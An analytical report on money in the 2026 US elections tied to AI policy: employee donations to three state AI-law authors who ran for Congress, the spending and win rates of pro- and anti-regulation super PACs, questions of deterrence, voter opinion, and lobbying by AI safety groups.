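A lost race can still provide useful information. After Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon in 2022, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* argued that the information gained might outweigh the costs of the race. The most useful information for Neyman's model would be the cost of a vote in an open primary. Either side in the Manhattan race could have measured part of that cost by mailing a random half of the buildings on its list, then surveying voters in both halves. Even a large trial would have cost little compared with the $26 million or more that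 outside groups spent on the Manhattan race.

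## Three authors of state AI laws who ran for Congress

Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel each sponsored a state AI law and ran for the US House as a Democrat in 2026. Bores lost a primary for a safe seat in Manhattan. Wiener beat another Democrat in San Francisco in November, and Rutinel unseated a Republican in Colorado.

In the table, the Anthropic employee figures come from Transformer's tracker of FEC filings as of mid-October 2026. The OpenAI employee figures come from Mission Local, which counted gifts from January 2025 to June 2026.

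| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener | Manny Rutinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | New York's 12th, safe for Democrats | California's 11th, safe for Democrats | Colorado's 8th, competitive |
| Main opponent in the deciding vote | Micah Lasher, Democrat | Connie Chan, Democrat | Gabe Evans, Republican incumbent |
| Gifts from Anthropic employees | $263,000 | $202,199 | $191,863 |
| Gifts from OpenAI employees | $86,000 | $93,000 | Not known |
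| Outside spending by supporters of AI regulation | About $19M | Not known, probably under $3M | About $1.6M |
| Result | Lost, 35% to 39% | Won, about 55% to 44% with 57% of votes counted | Won, 56% to 41% |

Transformer's list includes at least 35 Anthropic employees who gave to Rutinel, and at least 25 of them also gave to both Bores and Wiener. A few dozen people therefore gave most of the roughly $657,000 in the table's Anthropic row.

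### Alex Bores in Manhattan

New York's 12th district runs roughly from 14th Street to 110th Street. Eight Democrats were on the ballot to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring after 34 years in Congress. Bores represented the East Side in the state assembly, and Lasher represented the West Side. Their best-known rival was Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. Polls showed a tight race among the three, according to CBS News' *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*. Erik Bottcher, whom Neyman had expected to finish third, dropped out before the vote.

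By the end of March, employees of five technology companies had given Bores about $357,000, just over half of it from Anthropic's staff. Google employees gave $73,800, OpenAI employees $57,500, Microsoft employees $23,000 and Meta employees $16,250. By the end of June, 45 Anthropic employees had given $254,000 and 16 OpenAI employees had given $86,000, according to Mission Local. That combined $340,000 was about 12% of the campaign's total, which was at least $2.9 million. Each donor could give at most $3,500 for the primary, the only election Bores reached, so at most $213,500 of the $340,000 could have been for that election.

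Outside groups spent much more. Published totals for their support of Bores range from $5.5 million to $19 million because they cover different groups and dates. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* gave the lowest total in early June, almost three weeks before the vote. By then, Jobs and Democracy had spent $3 million, the super PAC You Can Push Back had spent $1.9 million, and Dream NYC had spent about $582,000.

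Jobs and Democracy then spent heavily in the last weeks. Mission Local puts its support for Bores at $13 million in the text and $15 million in the chart, both from filings up to June. NDTV Profit also reported $15 million for the Public First network after the November election, which matches the 81% of Jobs and Democracy's $18.5 million that went to Bores.

The highest totals include groups outside the Public First network. Politico counted around $18 million, and Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety. Jobs and Democracy's $15 million, the early June figures for the other two groups and about $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance make up $17.8 million of the $19 million. Dream NYC had received almost $1.1 million from its known donors, so it could have spent another $500,000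 or so before the vote. You Can Push Back may account for the rest.

Figures for Leading the Future's spending against Bores also vary. Its affiliate Think Big had spent $4.2 million by early June, and Mission Local reports $6 million by the end of the month. NDTV Profit and Rogelberg both report $8 million. Issue advertising may account for the difference.

Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, spent $10 million to help Lasher, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). Nearly all of this must have been outside spending, because gifts to campaigns are capped. Our Town Downtown's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* put super PAC spending on the race at $27 million. That equals the $19 million spent for Bores plus the $8 million spent against him, so it seems to leave out Bloomberg's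 money.

Including the campaigns' own funds, about $22 million supported Bores, and about $20 million either supported Lasher or attacked Bores. The two sides were therefore much closer in total funding than in spending by AI groups. Some of the attacks may have helped Schlossberg or another rival instead of Lasher.

Bores campaigned mainly on reining in AI companies and cited the attacks as evidence that this was needed. He argued that a vote for his opponents was a vote for unregulated AI. That argument was weak against Lasher, who had also sponsored the RAISE Act. When an interviewer asked, Bores could not name a policy on which he and Lasher disagreed.

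Bores's opponents Lasher and Schlossberg also attacked him over his support from Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who favours AI regulation. They claimed that Bores would be a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry.

Other subjects competed with AI for voters' attention. Jewish Insider reported that the candidates' views on Israel were a key focus of the race, although most of the leading candidates largely agreed. The district has the largest Jewish constituency in the country. Rogelberg reported that in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39.

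With most votes counted on 23 June, Lasher had 39%, Bores 35% and Schlossberg 10%. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Neither company had itself paid for advertisements in the race, but their executives and employees had helped pay for them.

Lasher's local support seems the best explanation for his win. He had worked for Nadler and been policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. The city comptroller and the Manhattan borough president also supported him. Rogelberg reported that observers had expected Lasher to win. Fame mattered less, since Schlossberg got only 10%. The strong year for Democrats can't explain the result, because all the candidates were Democrats.

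Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future entered the race and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of a seat. He also pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate Bores's defeat. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

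Calvin may be right that the attacks made Bores better known, and Jewish Insider agreed that AI-linked spending raised his profile. But new candidates often start low in the polls, and Bores's rise also coincided with millions of dollars of support. He became Lasher's closest rival despite the $8 million spent against him.

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

California's 11th district covers most of San Francisco. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, had represented the city for nearly 40 years. Wiener entered the race in October 2025, before Pelosi had said whether she would retire. This seems to have annoyed her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In race for Pelosi's seat, her famed political influence was a factor* (2026). She announced her retirement in November, and in May 2026 she endorsed Connie Chan, a member of the city's board of supervisors with strong labour union support.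 The third main candidate was Saikat Chakrabarti, a technology millionaire who put nearly $10 million of his own money into the race.

By the end of June, 34 Anthropic employees had given Wiener about $200,000 and 17 OpenAI employees had given him $93,000. Transformer's mid-October total for Anthropic employees is only about $2,000 higher. Most of these donors had probably given the $7,000 maximum, or close to it, before the general election campaign began. Unlike Bores, Wiener could also use the general-election half of each gift.

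Four employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave Wiener about $19,000. At least half of it came from Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later resigned to protest the company's AI contract with the Pentagon. Turner told Mission Local that he gave partly because no US law requires leading AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government.

NDTV Profit reported that Public First helped elect Wiener but did not say how much it spent. Jobs and Democracy's spending gives a rough upper limit. It spent about $3.5 million on races other than Bores's, including about $600,000 opposing Evans in Colorado. That leaves at most about $2.9 million for Wiener's race, and some of that must have gone to other Democrats. These figures leave out any issue advertising that Public First Action may have paid for.

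Wiener had a little outside help from groups with other aims. For example, J Street Action Fund, part of a liberal pro-Israel group, announced $60,000 of advertising for him in the primary. Leading the Future does not seem to have opposed him in that primary. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg in late June that the two sides of the AI dispute had fought each other only in the Manhattan race.

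Wiener wrote California's best-known AI bills, but AI was a minor theme of his campaign. He opened it by attacking President Trump and talking about the cost of housing, food and college. CBS News' *San Francisco state Sen. Scott Wiener announces 2026 run* (2025) listed some of the more than 100 laws he had passed, on subjects such as housing, health insurance and policing, without mentioning AI. Israel became a central issue in this race too. Wiener lost his leadership role in the state legislature's Jewish caucus after he accused Israel of genocide, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi's San Francisco seat in US midterms*.

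Wiener's campaign launched an AI chatbot parodying Chan and advertised it on billboards, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*, a news aggregator's summary. The campaign withdrew both after five days, when Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned them as a misuse of technology against a woman of colour. It said the chatbot was meant to draw attention to Chan's record on housing and transport.

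With about half the votes counted in the June primary, Wiener led with 41.3% to Chan's 28.6% and Chakrabarti's 14.9% (SFist, *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot*, 2026). In November, he led Chan 55% to 44% with 57% counted (KTVU, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). Chan conceded on 4 November but expected the gap to narrow significantly, so the final margin may be well below 11 points.

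Wiener probably won mainly because many people in the district had already voted for him. He had represented the whole city in the state senate since 2016 and had a strong base among its LGBTQ voters. As in Manhattan, both candidates were Democrats, so a good year for the party could not have decided the race.

Wiener's opponent, Chan, had struggled to gain support before Pelosi endorsed her. In June she beat Chakrabarti by a much larger margin than polls had suggested. Senator Adam Schiff and former mayor Willie Brown also supported her. Their help got Chan into the November election, but it was not enough to overcome Wiener's advantage.

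Money helped Chakrabarti even less. He finished third, although he could spend as much of his fortune as he liked because the cap on gifts doesn't apply to a candidate's own money. Chan made his wealth part of her message, asking supporters on primary night, "How does it feel to beat $10 million?!"

Anthropic and OpenAI employees gave Wiener about $293,000, much less than Chakrabarti spent. At $200 per vote, that would have added about 1,500 votes, probably too few to explain Wiener's lead. The gifts may have had a larger effect if they arrived early and helped establish him as the favourite, but the available totals do not show when each donor gave.

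### Manny Rutinel north of Denver

Colorado's 8th district stretches from Denver's northern suburbs to Greeley. An independent commission drew it in 2021 to be competitive. Yadira Caraveo, a Democrat, won its first election in 2022 by 1,632 votes. In 2024 she conceded to Gabe Evans, a Republican, when he led by 2,596 votes, according to Colorado Public Radio's *Republican Gabe Evans wins Colorado's 8th Congressional District* (2024). In 2026 Rutinel first had to beat Shannon Bird, a former state representative, in the Democratic primary on 30 June.

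By mid-October, Anthropic employees had given Rutinel $191,863, almost as much as they gave Wiener, even though Rutinel's law dealt with discrimination by AI systems and not with catastrophes. Some donors may have valued a legislator who had already taken on the industry, while others may have wanted Democrats to win a competitive seat. The employees' donations were only about 2% of the $9.5 million Rutinel had raised by then. He thanked "over one hundred thousand grassroots donors" in his victory statement.

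In the primary, groups that work to elect Latinos spent $3 million to help Rutinel, according to KUNC's *Manny Rutinel defeats Shannon Bird in Democratic primary* (2026). A PAC funded by Larsen, the billionaire who had also supported Bores, spent $980,000 to support him. Women Vote, a super PAC tied to EMILYs List, spent about $1.3 million on advertisements attacking Rutinel, and an abortion-rights group spent about $90,000 supporting Bird.

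In the general election, Jobs and Democracy spent about $599,000 against Evans. With Larsen's PAC, this makes almost $1.6 million from supporters of AI regulation. Super PACs spent more than $32 million on the race in total, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026), so supporters of AI regulation supplied about 5% of the outside money. (Larsen may also have had other reasons to support Rutinel.)

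AI doesn't seem to have been a main theme in either election. Rutinel and Bird agreed on nearly every issue, but they clashed over a bill to limit local cooperation with immigration authorities, and Rutinel argued that a Latino should represent a district where about 40% of residents are Latino. Against Evans, Rutinel talked about health care, food prices and growing up with a single mother who relied on Medicaid and food stamps. Evans campaigned on border security, public safety and the cost of living. One television ad called Rutinel an opportunist, and another blamed Evans for rising health costs, according to CBS News' *Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel projected to unseat Republican Congressman Gabe Evans*.

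Rutinel did make his opponents' spending part of his message. Townhall's *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue* (2026) quotes him saying that "neither a trillionaire nor the President" could buy the election. The trillionaire was probably Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections and whose company xAI had sued to stop Rutinel's AI law.

Rutinel won the primary with 63% to Bird's 32%, a margin of about 24,000 votes. In November he beat Evans by 15 points, the widest margin in the district's short history. His lead grew from more than 32,000 votes on election night to about 43,000.

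The strong Democratic year is the most convincing explanation for the November result. Evans had won the district by less than one point in 2024, and a Republican poll in September 2026 still had him two points ahead. At $200 per vote, Jobs and Democracy's $599,000 would have bought about 3,000 votes. Even an implausibly low $50 per vote would have yielded only about 12,000, well short of Rutinel's margin.

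The primary was AI donors' best chance to influence who would hold the seat, since any Democrat might have won it in November. Polls by the Democratic firm GBAO had Rutinel a point behind Bird in late April and 13 points ahead by mid-June. The outside spending could explain that shift, but Rutinel had also raised nearly twice as much as Bird and had the endorsement of Ken Salazar, the first Latino to represent Colorado in the Senate. Rutinel's appeal to Latino voters probably mattered too. At $200 per vote, Larsen's $980,000 would have added about 4,900 votes, or about a fifth of Rutinel's margin over Bird.

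### What the candidates said they would do about AI

Rutinel gave the fewest clues about his plans on AI. The victory statement Townhall printed covers hunger, health care and money in politics but does not mention AI. Donors who care about AI could judge him mainly by the Colorado law, which the state has since replaced with a weaker one.

Wiener said more, but his pledges were general. In one victory message he promised to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence". In his main statement he said that "people — not massive corporations" should decide what works for the country, including on AI (Los Angeles Times, *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat*, 2026). He also listed housing, health care and public transport among his priorities. His record on SB 1047 and SB 53 is a better guide to the kind of AI bill he might write.

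Bores had promised the most on AI, and he supported the right of states to pass their own safety laws. After the primary, Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI regulation agenda, according to Rogelberg. Lasher also supports a moratorium on building data centres. Bores's donors may therefore still get a vote for many of the policies they wanted, although Lasher has given less indication that he would make AI safety his main focus.

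Wiener and Lasher may soon have to vote on the FRONTIER Act. A general promise to regulate AI does not show whether either would accept limits on state laws in return for a strong federal law.

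## What the super PACs achieved in 2026

Leading the Future, the industry-funded network, had a much higher win rate than Public First, its pro-regulation rival. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed (85%) won. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. NDTV Profit published these tallies in the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still uncalled, so its final total is between 41 and 43 wins. One of the two was the Mississippi Senate race, where it backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. The article listed no undecided races for Public First.

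Both networks claimed success. Brad Carson of Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that no AI law can pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Fortune had concluded in June, after 35 elections, that AI companies were getting very little for their money.

### Why win rates measure the choice of races

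A group's win rate can overstate its influence if it backs candidates who would have won anyway, and this may be true of two of Leading the Future's early victories. Its Republican affiliate, American Mission, spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann in the March Texas primaries. Both had President Trump's endorsement, and both avoided a runoff by winning more than half the vote. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race had ever been close. That is likely, although $750,000 of advertising could have helped push a strong candidate past 50%. All three candidates Public First backed in that month's Texas primaries went to runoffs.

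Molly White calls this approach "back the winners" and traces it to the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, 32 of the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the company Coinbase, already had at least a 75% chance of winning, according to White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She argues that spending small sums on near-certain winners buys loyalty and improves a group's win rate.

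On election night, White's *Election results* listed 88 seats where crypto and AI super PACs had spent money in the primaries. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of their money, $37.6 million, had gone to the losing side. The $19 million spent for Alex Bores in Manhattan probably makes up about half of that amount.

The AI networks mostly stayed out of close races in the general election. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries and about $8.5 million on the general election. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, Leading the Future had put 31% of its general-election money into competitive races, all of it for one senator in South Carolina.

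Spending in the last days raised the share that went to contested general elections. By the end, Leading the Future's committees had spent $4.8 million on that senator, and Public First had spent about $600,000 in Colorado. If all of this counts as contested, the share was about 9% of the two networks' independent expenditures ($37 million and $26 million).

Despite the 5% figure, Sledge found that most of the networks' primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. Leading the Future told TechCrunch that it focused on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Research on campaign spending gives some support to the point about making candidates known.

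Even the early primaries drew conflicting assessments. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI and crypto industries, taken together, "spent big and lost often" in Illinois in March. Leading the Future, judging only its own results, claimed victory there because it had spent more than $1 million to help Melissa Bean win a Democratic primary, according to Fox News.

### The main contests

The table covers the most important races except those of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Guardrails Alliance favours regulation but is separate from Public First.

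| Contest | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8M for Darline Graham (Republican) from Leading the Future's committees | Graham lost |
| Montana's 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) from American Mission; Guardrails Alliance spent against him | Flint lost |
| North Carolina's 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) from American Mission in the primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance in the general election | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
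| North Carolina's 4th district, Democratic primary | $1.62M for Valerie Foushee from Public First's Jobs and Democracy | Foushee won narrowly |
| California's 34th district | Guardrails Alliance spent against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat) and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres | Gomez lost to Gonzalez-Torres |
| Alabama's 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) from the Public First network in the primary | Marques won the primary and lost in November |
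| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) from the Public First network in the primary | Ricketts won |

South Carolina was the industry's worst result. Trump carried the state by 18 points in 2024, but Graham got only 46.5% and lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future's allies spent most heavily in the last weeks, when the seat was already in danger, so the loss is not evidence that their advertisements hurt her. At the $200 per vote that political scientists estimated for Senate races, $4.8 million would have bought about 24,000 votes, or 1.6 points in an election with 1.5 million voters.

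Flint lost in a district that Fox News had described as reliably Republican when Leading the Future announced its support for him in spring 2026. In September the network began a $2 million campaign for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. All four states normally vote Republican, but Graham lost and the Mississippi race was too close to call for days.

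Guardrails Alliance opposed Flint, Buckhout and Gomez, who all lost. Daily Caller News Foundation reported that it spent more than $1 million each against Flint and Gomez, though UA.News's report could mean $1 million for the two combined. The Democrats' strong year probably explains the results in Montana and North Carolina, but it cannot explain the result in Los Angeles, where Gomez, a sitting Democrat, lost to a progressive challenger. The Gomez race is therefore the most interesting of the three successes for Guardrails Alliance, though the challenger's own campaign and local discontent with Gomez may have mattered more than the money.

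Foushee's primary is probably the best example in 2026 of AI money deciding who holds a seat. Jobs and Democracy spent its $1.62 million in the final week, and she led Nida Allam, a progressive county commissioner, by little more than 1,000 votes before a recount, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The spending could account for her entire lead if each net vote cost $1,600 or less. Most estimates of the cost of a vote are far lower, although none is for advertising in the last week of a House primary.

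The Republicans Public First backed did worse than its Democrats. Marques lost in Alabama even though the state had redrawn the district to favour his party. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks, was among the winners. The wave hurt Republicans on both sides of the AI dispute. In the closest races, most Republicans supported by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans for the Senate in Maine, Michigan, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

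Public First still has a reason to spend on Republicans, because an AI law will need at least four of their votes in the Senate. Ricketts is one of the few possible supporters of such a law whom the network can say it helped, but its $263,000 was a small part of what outside groups spent for him. The crypto industry spent $13.5 million against his opponent.

### Did Public First back the right people?

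Critics accuse Public First of supporting candidates who had done little on AI. Transformer found that Colin Allred and Alexandra Mealer, two of the three Texans the group backed in March, had almost no public record on the subject. Mealer's website promised "American Dominance in Critical Technology", a slogan that an industry-backed candidate could also have used. A representative of Public First replied that both had expressed "strong views" on AI in private. That may be true, but voters and small donors cannot check private views, which are also easier for a candidate to abandon than public ones.

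The other complaint is that the group spent money against candidates who wanted strict rules. The Nation (2026) objected that Jobs and Democracy had helped Foushee beat Allam, who promised to take on the AI lobby. It called the committee Anthropic's super PAC, although Anthropic's own donations cannot be spent on elections, but its objection does not depend on that label. Foushee's district is safe for Democrats, so the choice was between two Democrats who both favoured regulation, and the $1.62 million may have bought only a small change in policy.

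The best defense of Public First's support for Foushee is that she co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, which gives her more influence over a bill than a newcomer would have. After the election she promised to demand federal "transparency, accountability, and technical standards" for generative AI. Transformer also credited the group with spending where it might change the outcome rather than on easy wins. A donor who wants a few committed champions could still reasonably prefer Allam's promises to Foushee's seniority.

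### Deterrence

A super PAC can also influence legislators whose races it never enters. If it spends heavily against one author of an AI bill, other legislators may weaken their own AI bills or decide not to write them. White told NPR that a major aim of the AI super PACs was "sending a message to other candidates", and that one junior member would have little effect on AI law (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Leading the Future's $8 million against Bores was a large sum for one House seat, but spread over the other 534 members of Congress it comes to about $15,000 each.

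Deterrence works only if legislators believe that the money caused the defeat and that the same could happen to them. Those beliefs could be mistaken, so deterrence could succeed or fail regardless of how many votes the advertisements changed.

#### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC that Leading the Future copied, spent about $10 million in early 2024 against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate who had criticised the industry. Its advertisements did not mention crypto. Porter finished third in the primary. That autumn Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, and he lost. Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

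Congress then became much friendlier to the industry. In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which set federal rules for stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the dollar). Eighteen Democratic senators had voted for it. Many people credit Fairshake with the change in Congress.

The evidence for this is suggestive, but other causes could have produced the same votes. Porter was running against Adam Schiff, who had more money and better-known allies. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by 11, so Trump's strength there may explain the loss. Trump had also embraced crypto, and Republicans controlled both houses when the stablecoin law passed. Some Democrats may have supported it because they thought stablecoins needed rules. No study has separated the effect of Fairshake's money from these other explanations.

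Brown then ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won, despite more than $64 million in crypto spending against him and for his opponent. White thinks legislators now have much less reason to fear Fairshake. Brown's win doesn't show the effect of advertising any more clearly than his defeat did, because 2024 was a bad year for Democrats and 2026 was an equally good one. But deterrence depends on what politicians conclude, and Brown had been the most famous example of crypto money ending a career.

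#### Signs that it worked for AI

The super PACs may have begun to affect policy in New York before anyone voted. In late 2025, shortly after Leading the Future's first advertisements against Bores, Governor Kathy Hochul was considering a weaker version of his RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. She later weakened it. However, the network had spent only $118,350 on those advertisements, and companies were already lobbying her directly, so the timing is weak evidence that the advertisements influenced her.

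In April 2026, Eric Neyman reported that advisers in Washington were telling members of Congress to avoid safety positions for fear of Leading the Future. This fits the theory more closely, but the account is second-hand and predates the primary, and Neyman was raising money for Bores when he repeated it.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project also believes the network set out to frighten legislators into "not sticking their necks out". Her claim is about the network's intent, which is easier to establish than whether it succeeded.

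Leading the Future may not need to frighten many members of Congress. A bill can fail in either house or be vetoed, so a few reluctant members in the right places can be enough to stop it. Matt Sledge suggested in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that the network backed candidates in safe seats to gain friends who could stop regulation. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support, now stresses "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" in federal law, though he may well have held that view before the money arrived.

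#### Signs that it failed

Bores's defeat was a weak deterrent to other legislators. The attacks made him better known, he finished second in a crowded race, and the winner had sponsored the same law. Supporters of regulation also spent about $19 million to help him. Another legislator could conclude that writing an AI bill attracts wealthy supporters as well as powerful opponents.

Several politicians have defied the industry since then, or had just done so:

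- Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whom the White House pressed to drop an AI bill, won his contest for the state senate in June.
- Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future supported with over $2 million in his successful campaign for governor of Florida, came out for state AI rules that its donors oppose. Public First ran advertisements for him too.
- Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" after his election to the House.
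- Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost.

Donalds and McAdams are the most informative of these cases, because they accepted the network's help and still supported rules. If supporting friendly candidates does not secure their loyalty, the network has to rely more on spending against hostile ones. Threats from progressives such as Senator Ed Markey, who promised technology executives a flood of subpoenas after the election, are weak evidence that the spending does not deter politicians, because he was never likely to be deterred.

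Deterrence is hard to measure because legislators rarely announce that they have decided not to write a bill. A list of those who spoke up will therefore always understate it. The pressure on Fiefia is public only because he talked about it, and it came from the White House, not a super PAC.

### Why the networks retreated

In the autumn the networks cut their spending sharply. Sledge and the observers he interviewed think the networks realised how unpopular AI had become. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an *In These Times* opinion article by two campaigners, claims that Leading the Future pulled back because it feared its support would hurt its candidates. The article misdescribes who runs the network, so it is not a strong source on the network's motives. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and by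 the middle of that month Greg Brockman and Ron Conway had both declined to give more.

Low spending on the general election could have explanations other than unpopularity. Public First, which argues for the more popular position, had spent only $1.1 million on the general election by 26 October. Both networks had reason to prefer primaries, where money has more effect. A super PAC that needs allies in both parties also has little to gain from helping one of them win a seat.

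Whatever the reason, the retreat makes Leading the Future less of a threat to other candidates. The network had opposed only Bores by the time he lost, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. It ended the cycle with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against him, but opponents now cannot be sure its donors still want the publicity.

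### What voters thought about AI

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation reported that 56% of voters on election day called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their decision. In These Times, citing the Wall Street Journal, gives the same percentage for data centres alone, so both probably describe the same question. Voters restricted data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures by Stan's count, while NDTV Profit counted 43 cities that did so.

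This was a large change from June, when a Blue Rose Research survey ranked AI 29th of 39 issues. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since people are more likely to say that AI mattered to their vote than to choose it over the cost of living. In July, Axios judged that no candidate was clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The November results do not contradict that, because Democrats also won where AI was hardly an issue.

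Voters may also oppose data centres because they want lower electricity bills, yet have no view on frontier safety laws, such as requirements that developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats in Ohio, Texas, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned against data centres or large technology companies. Few of them said anything about the rules that AI safety donors care about most.

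The change still matters for deterrence. Few Americans owned crypto, so legislators lost little by giving way to the industry. A year before the election, Weigel (2025) pointed out this difference between crypto and AI in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective now expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending.

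His prediction assumes that voters notice who is paying. According to Bot Mutiny, Data for Progress polled over 3,000 people in three Midwestern states, and about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had backed that candidate. Guardrails Alliance commissioned the poll, and its result applies only to voters who know about the backing. American Mission's advertisement for Gober called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI regulation, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). The Tech Oversight Project has collected more than 175 advertisements by AI super PACs and found that most do not discuss AI, Jenkins reported. Politicians and their consultants will learn that the industry paid for these advertisements, but many of the voters who saw them never will.

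### What would show deterrence in the next Congress

The strongest evidence that Leading the Future frightens members of Congress would come from those who expect a serious primary in 2028. If it does, they should become less willing to sponsor AI safety bills than members with no likely challenger, and the gap should widen as the primaries approach. Researchers would need to compare each member with their own record in 2025–26, because members in exposed seats may always have been more cautious.

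The FRONTIER Act offers a more specific test. If it reaches a vote, members will have to choose whether federal law limits how strict state laws can be or only sets a minimum standard. Researchers could then compare the votes of Democrats whom Leading the Future backed, such as Panetta, McAdams and Jared Moskowitz of Florida, with those of similar Democrats who received nothing. A difference alone would not show that the network influenced their votes, since it chose people it expected to agree with. It would be better evidence if a member who had publicly supported stronger state laws voted to override them after receiving money or a threat.

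State legislatures are also worth watching, because Bores, Wiener and Rutinel all wrote their AI laws there. Legislators who want to run for Congress would have the most reason to avoid the subject. If several of their staff independently describe the same advice, their accounts could reveal bills that were planned but never introduced.

A count of AI bills will not show whether the super PACs have persuaded some members to stay quiet. Democrats will control both houses from January, and voters are angrier about AI than they were in 2024, so the number of bills will probably rise either way.

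## What lobbying and advocacy money buys

The candidates who won in November will start voting on AI bills in January, and lobbyists will work on those bills long before any vote. A 501(c)(4) can spend a donor's gift on this work without getting involved in elections. AI safety groups have spent a few million dollars a year on it, mostly in Washington, Sacramento and Albany. Their spending is much easier to measure than its effects.

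### How an advocacy group uses a gift

Two of these groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, ran similar campaigns in three Republican-led states in early 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) traced the campaigns through public records. In Nebraska, both groups hired lobbyists from the same law firm within days of each other, and on 15 January a Republican legislator introduced a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety plans. By mid-March the groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there, not counting their own staff's time.

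In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, who introduced a similar bill days later. Encode then paid for a poll, which found broad support for the bill, and quoted the result in mass texts urging voters to contact their representatives. In Tennessee, the two groups run a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which relies heavily on another poll they commissioned.

The order of events that the article treats as suspicious is normal. A group that wants a bill usually hires lobbyists first, because a legislator who agrees to sponsor it needs someone to explain it to colleagues and answer objections. The Secure AI Project told the Examiner that many elected officials approach the group. Neither the article nor the group's statement establishes who wrote the first drafts.

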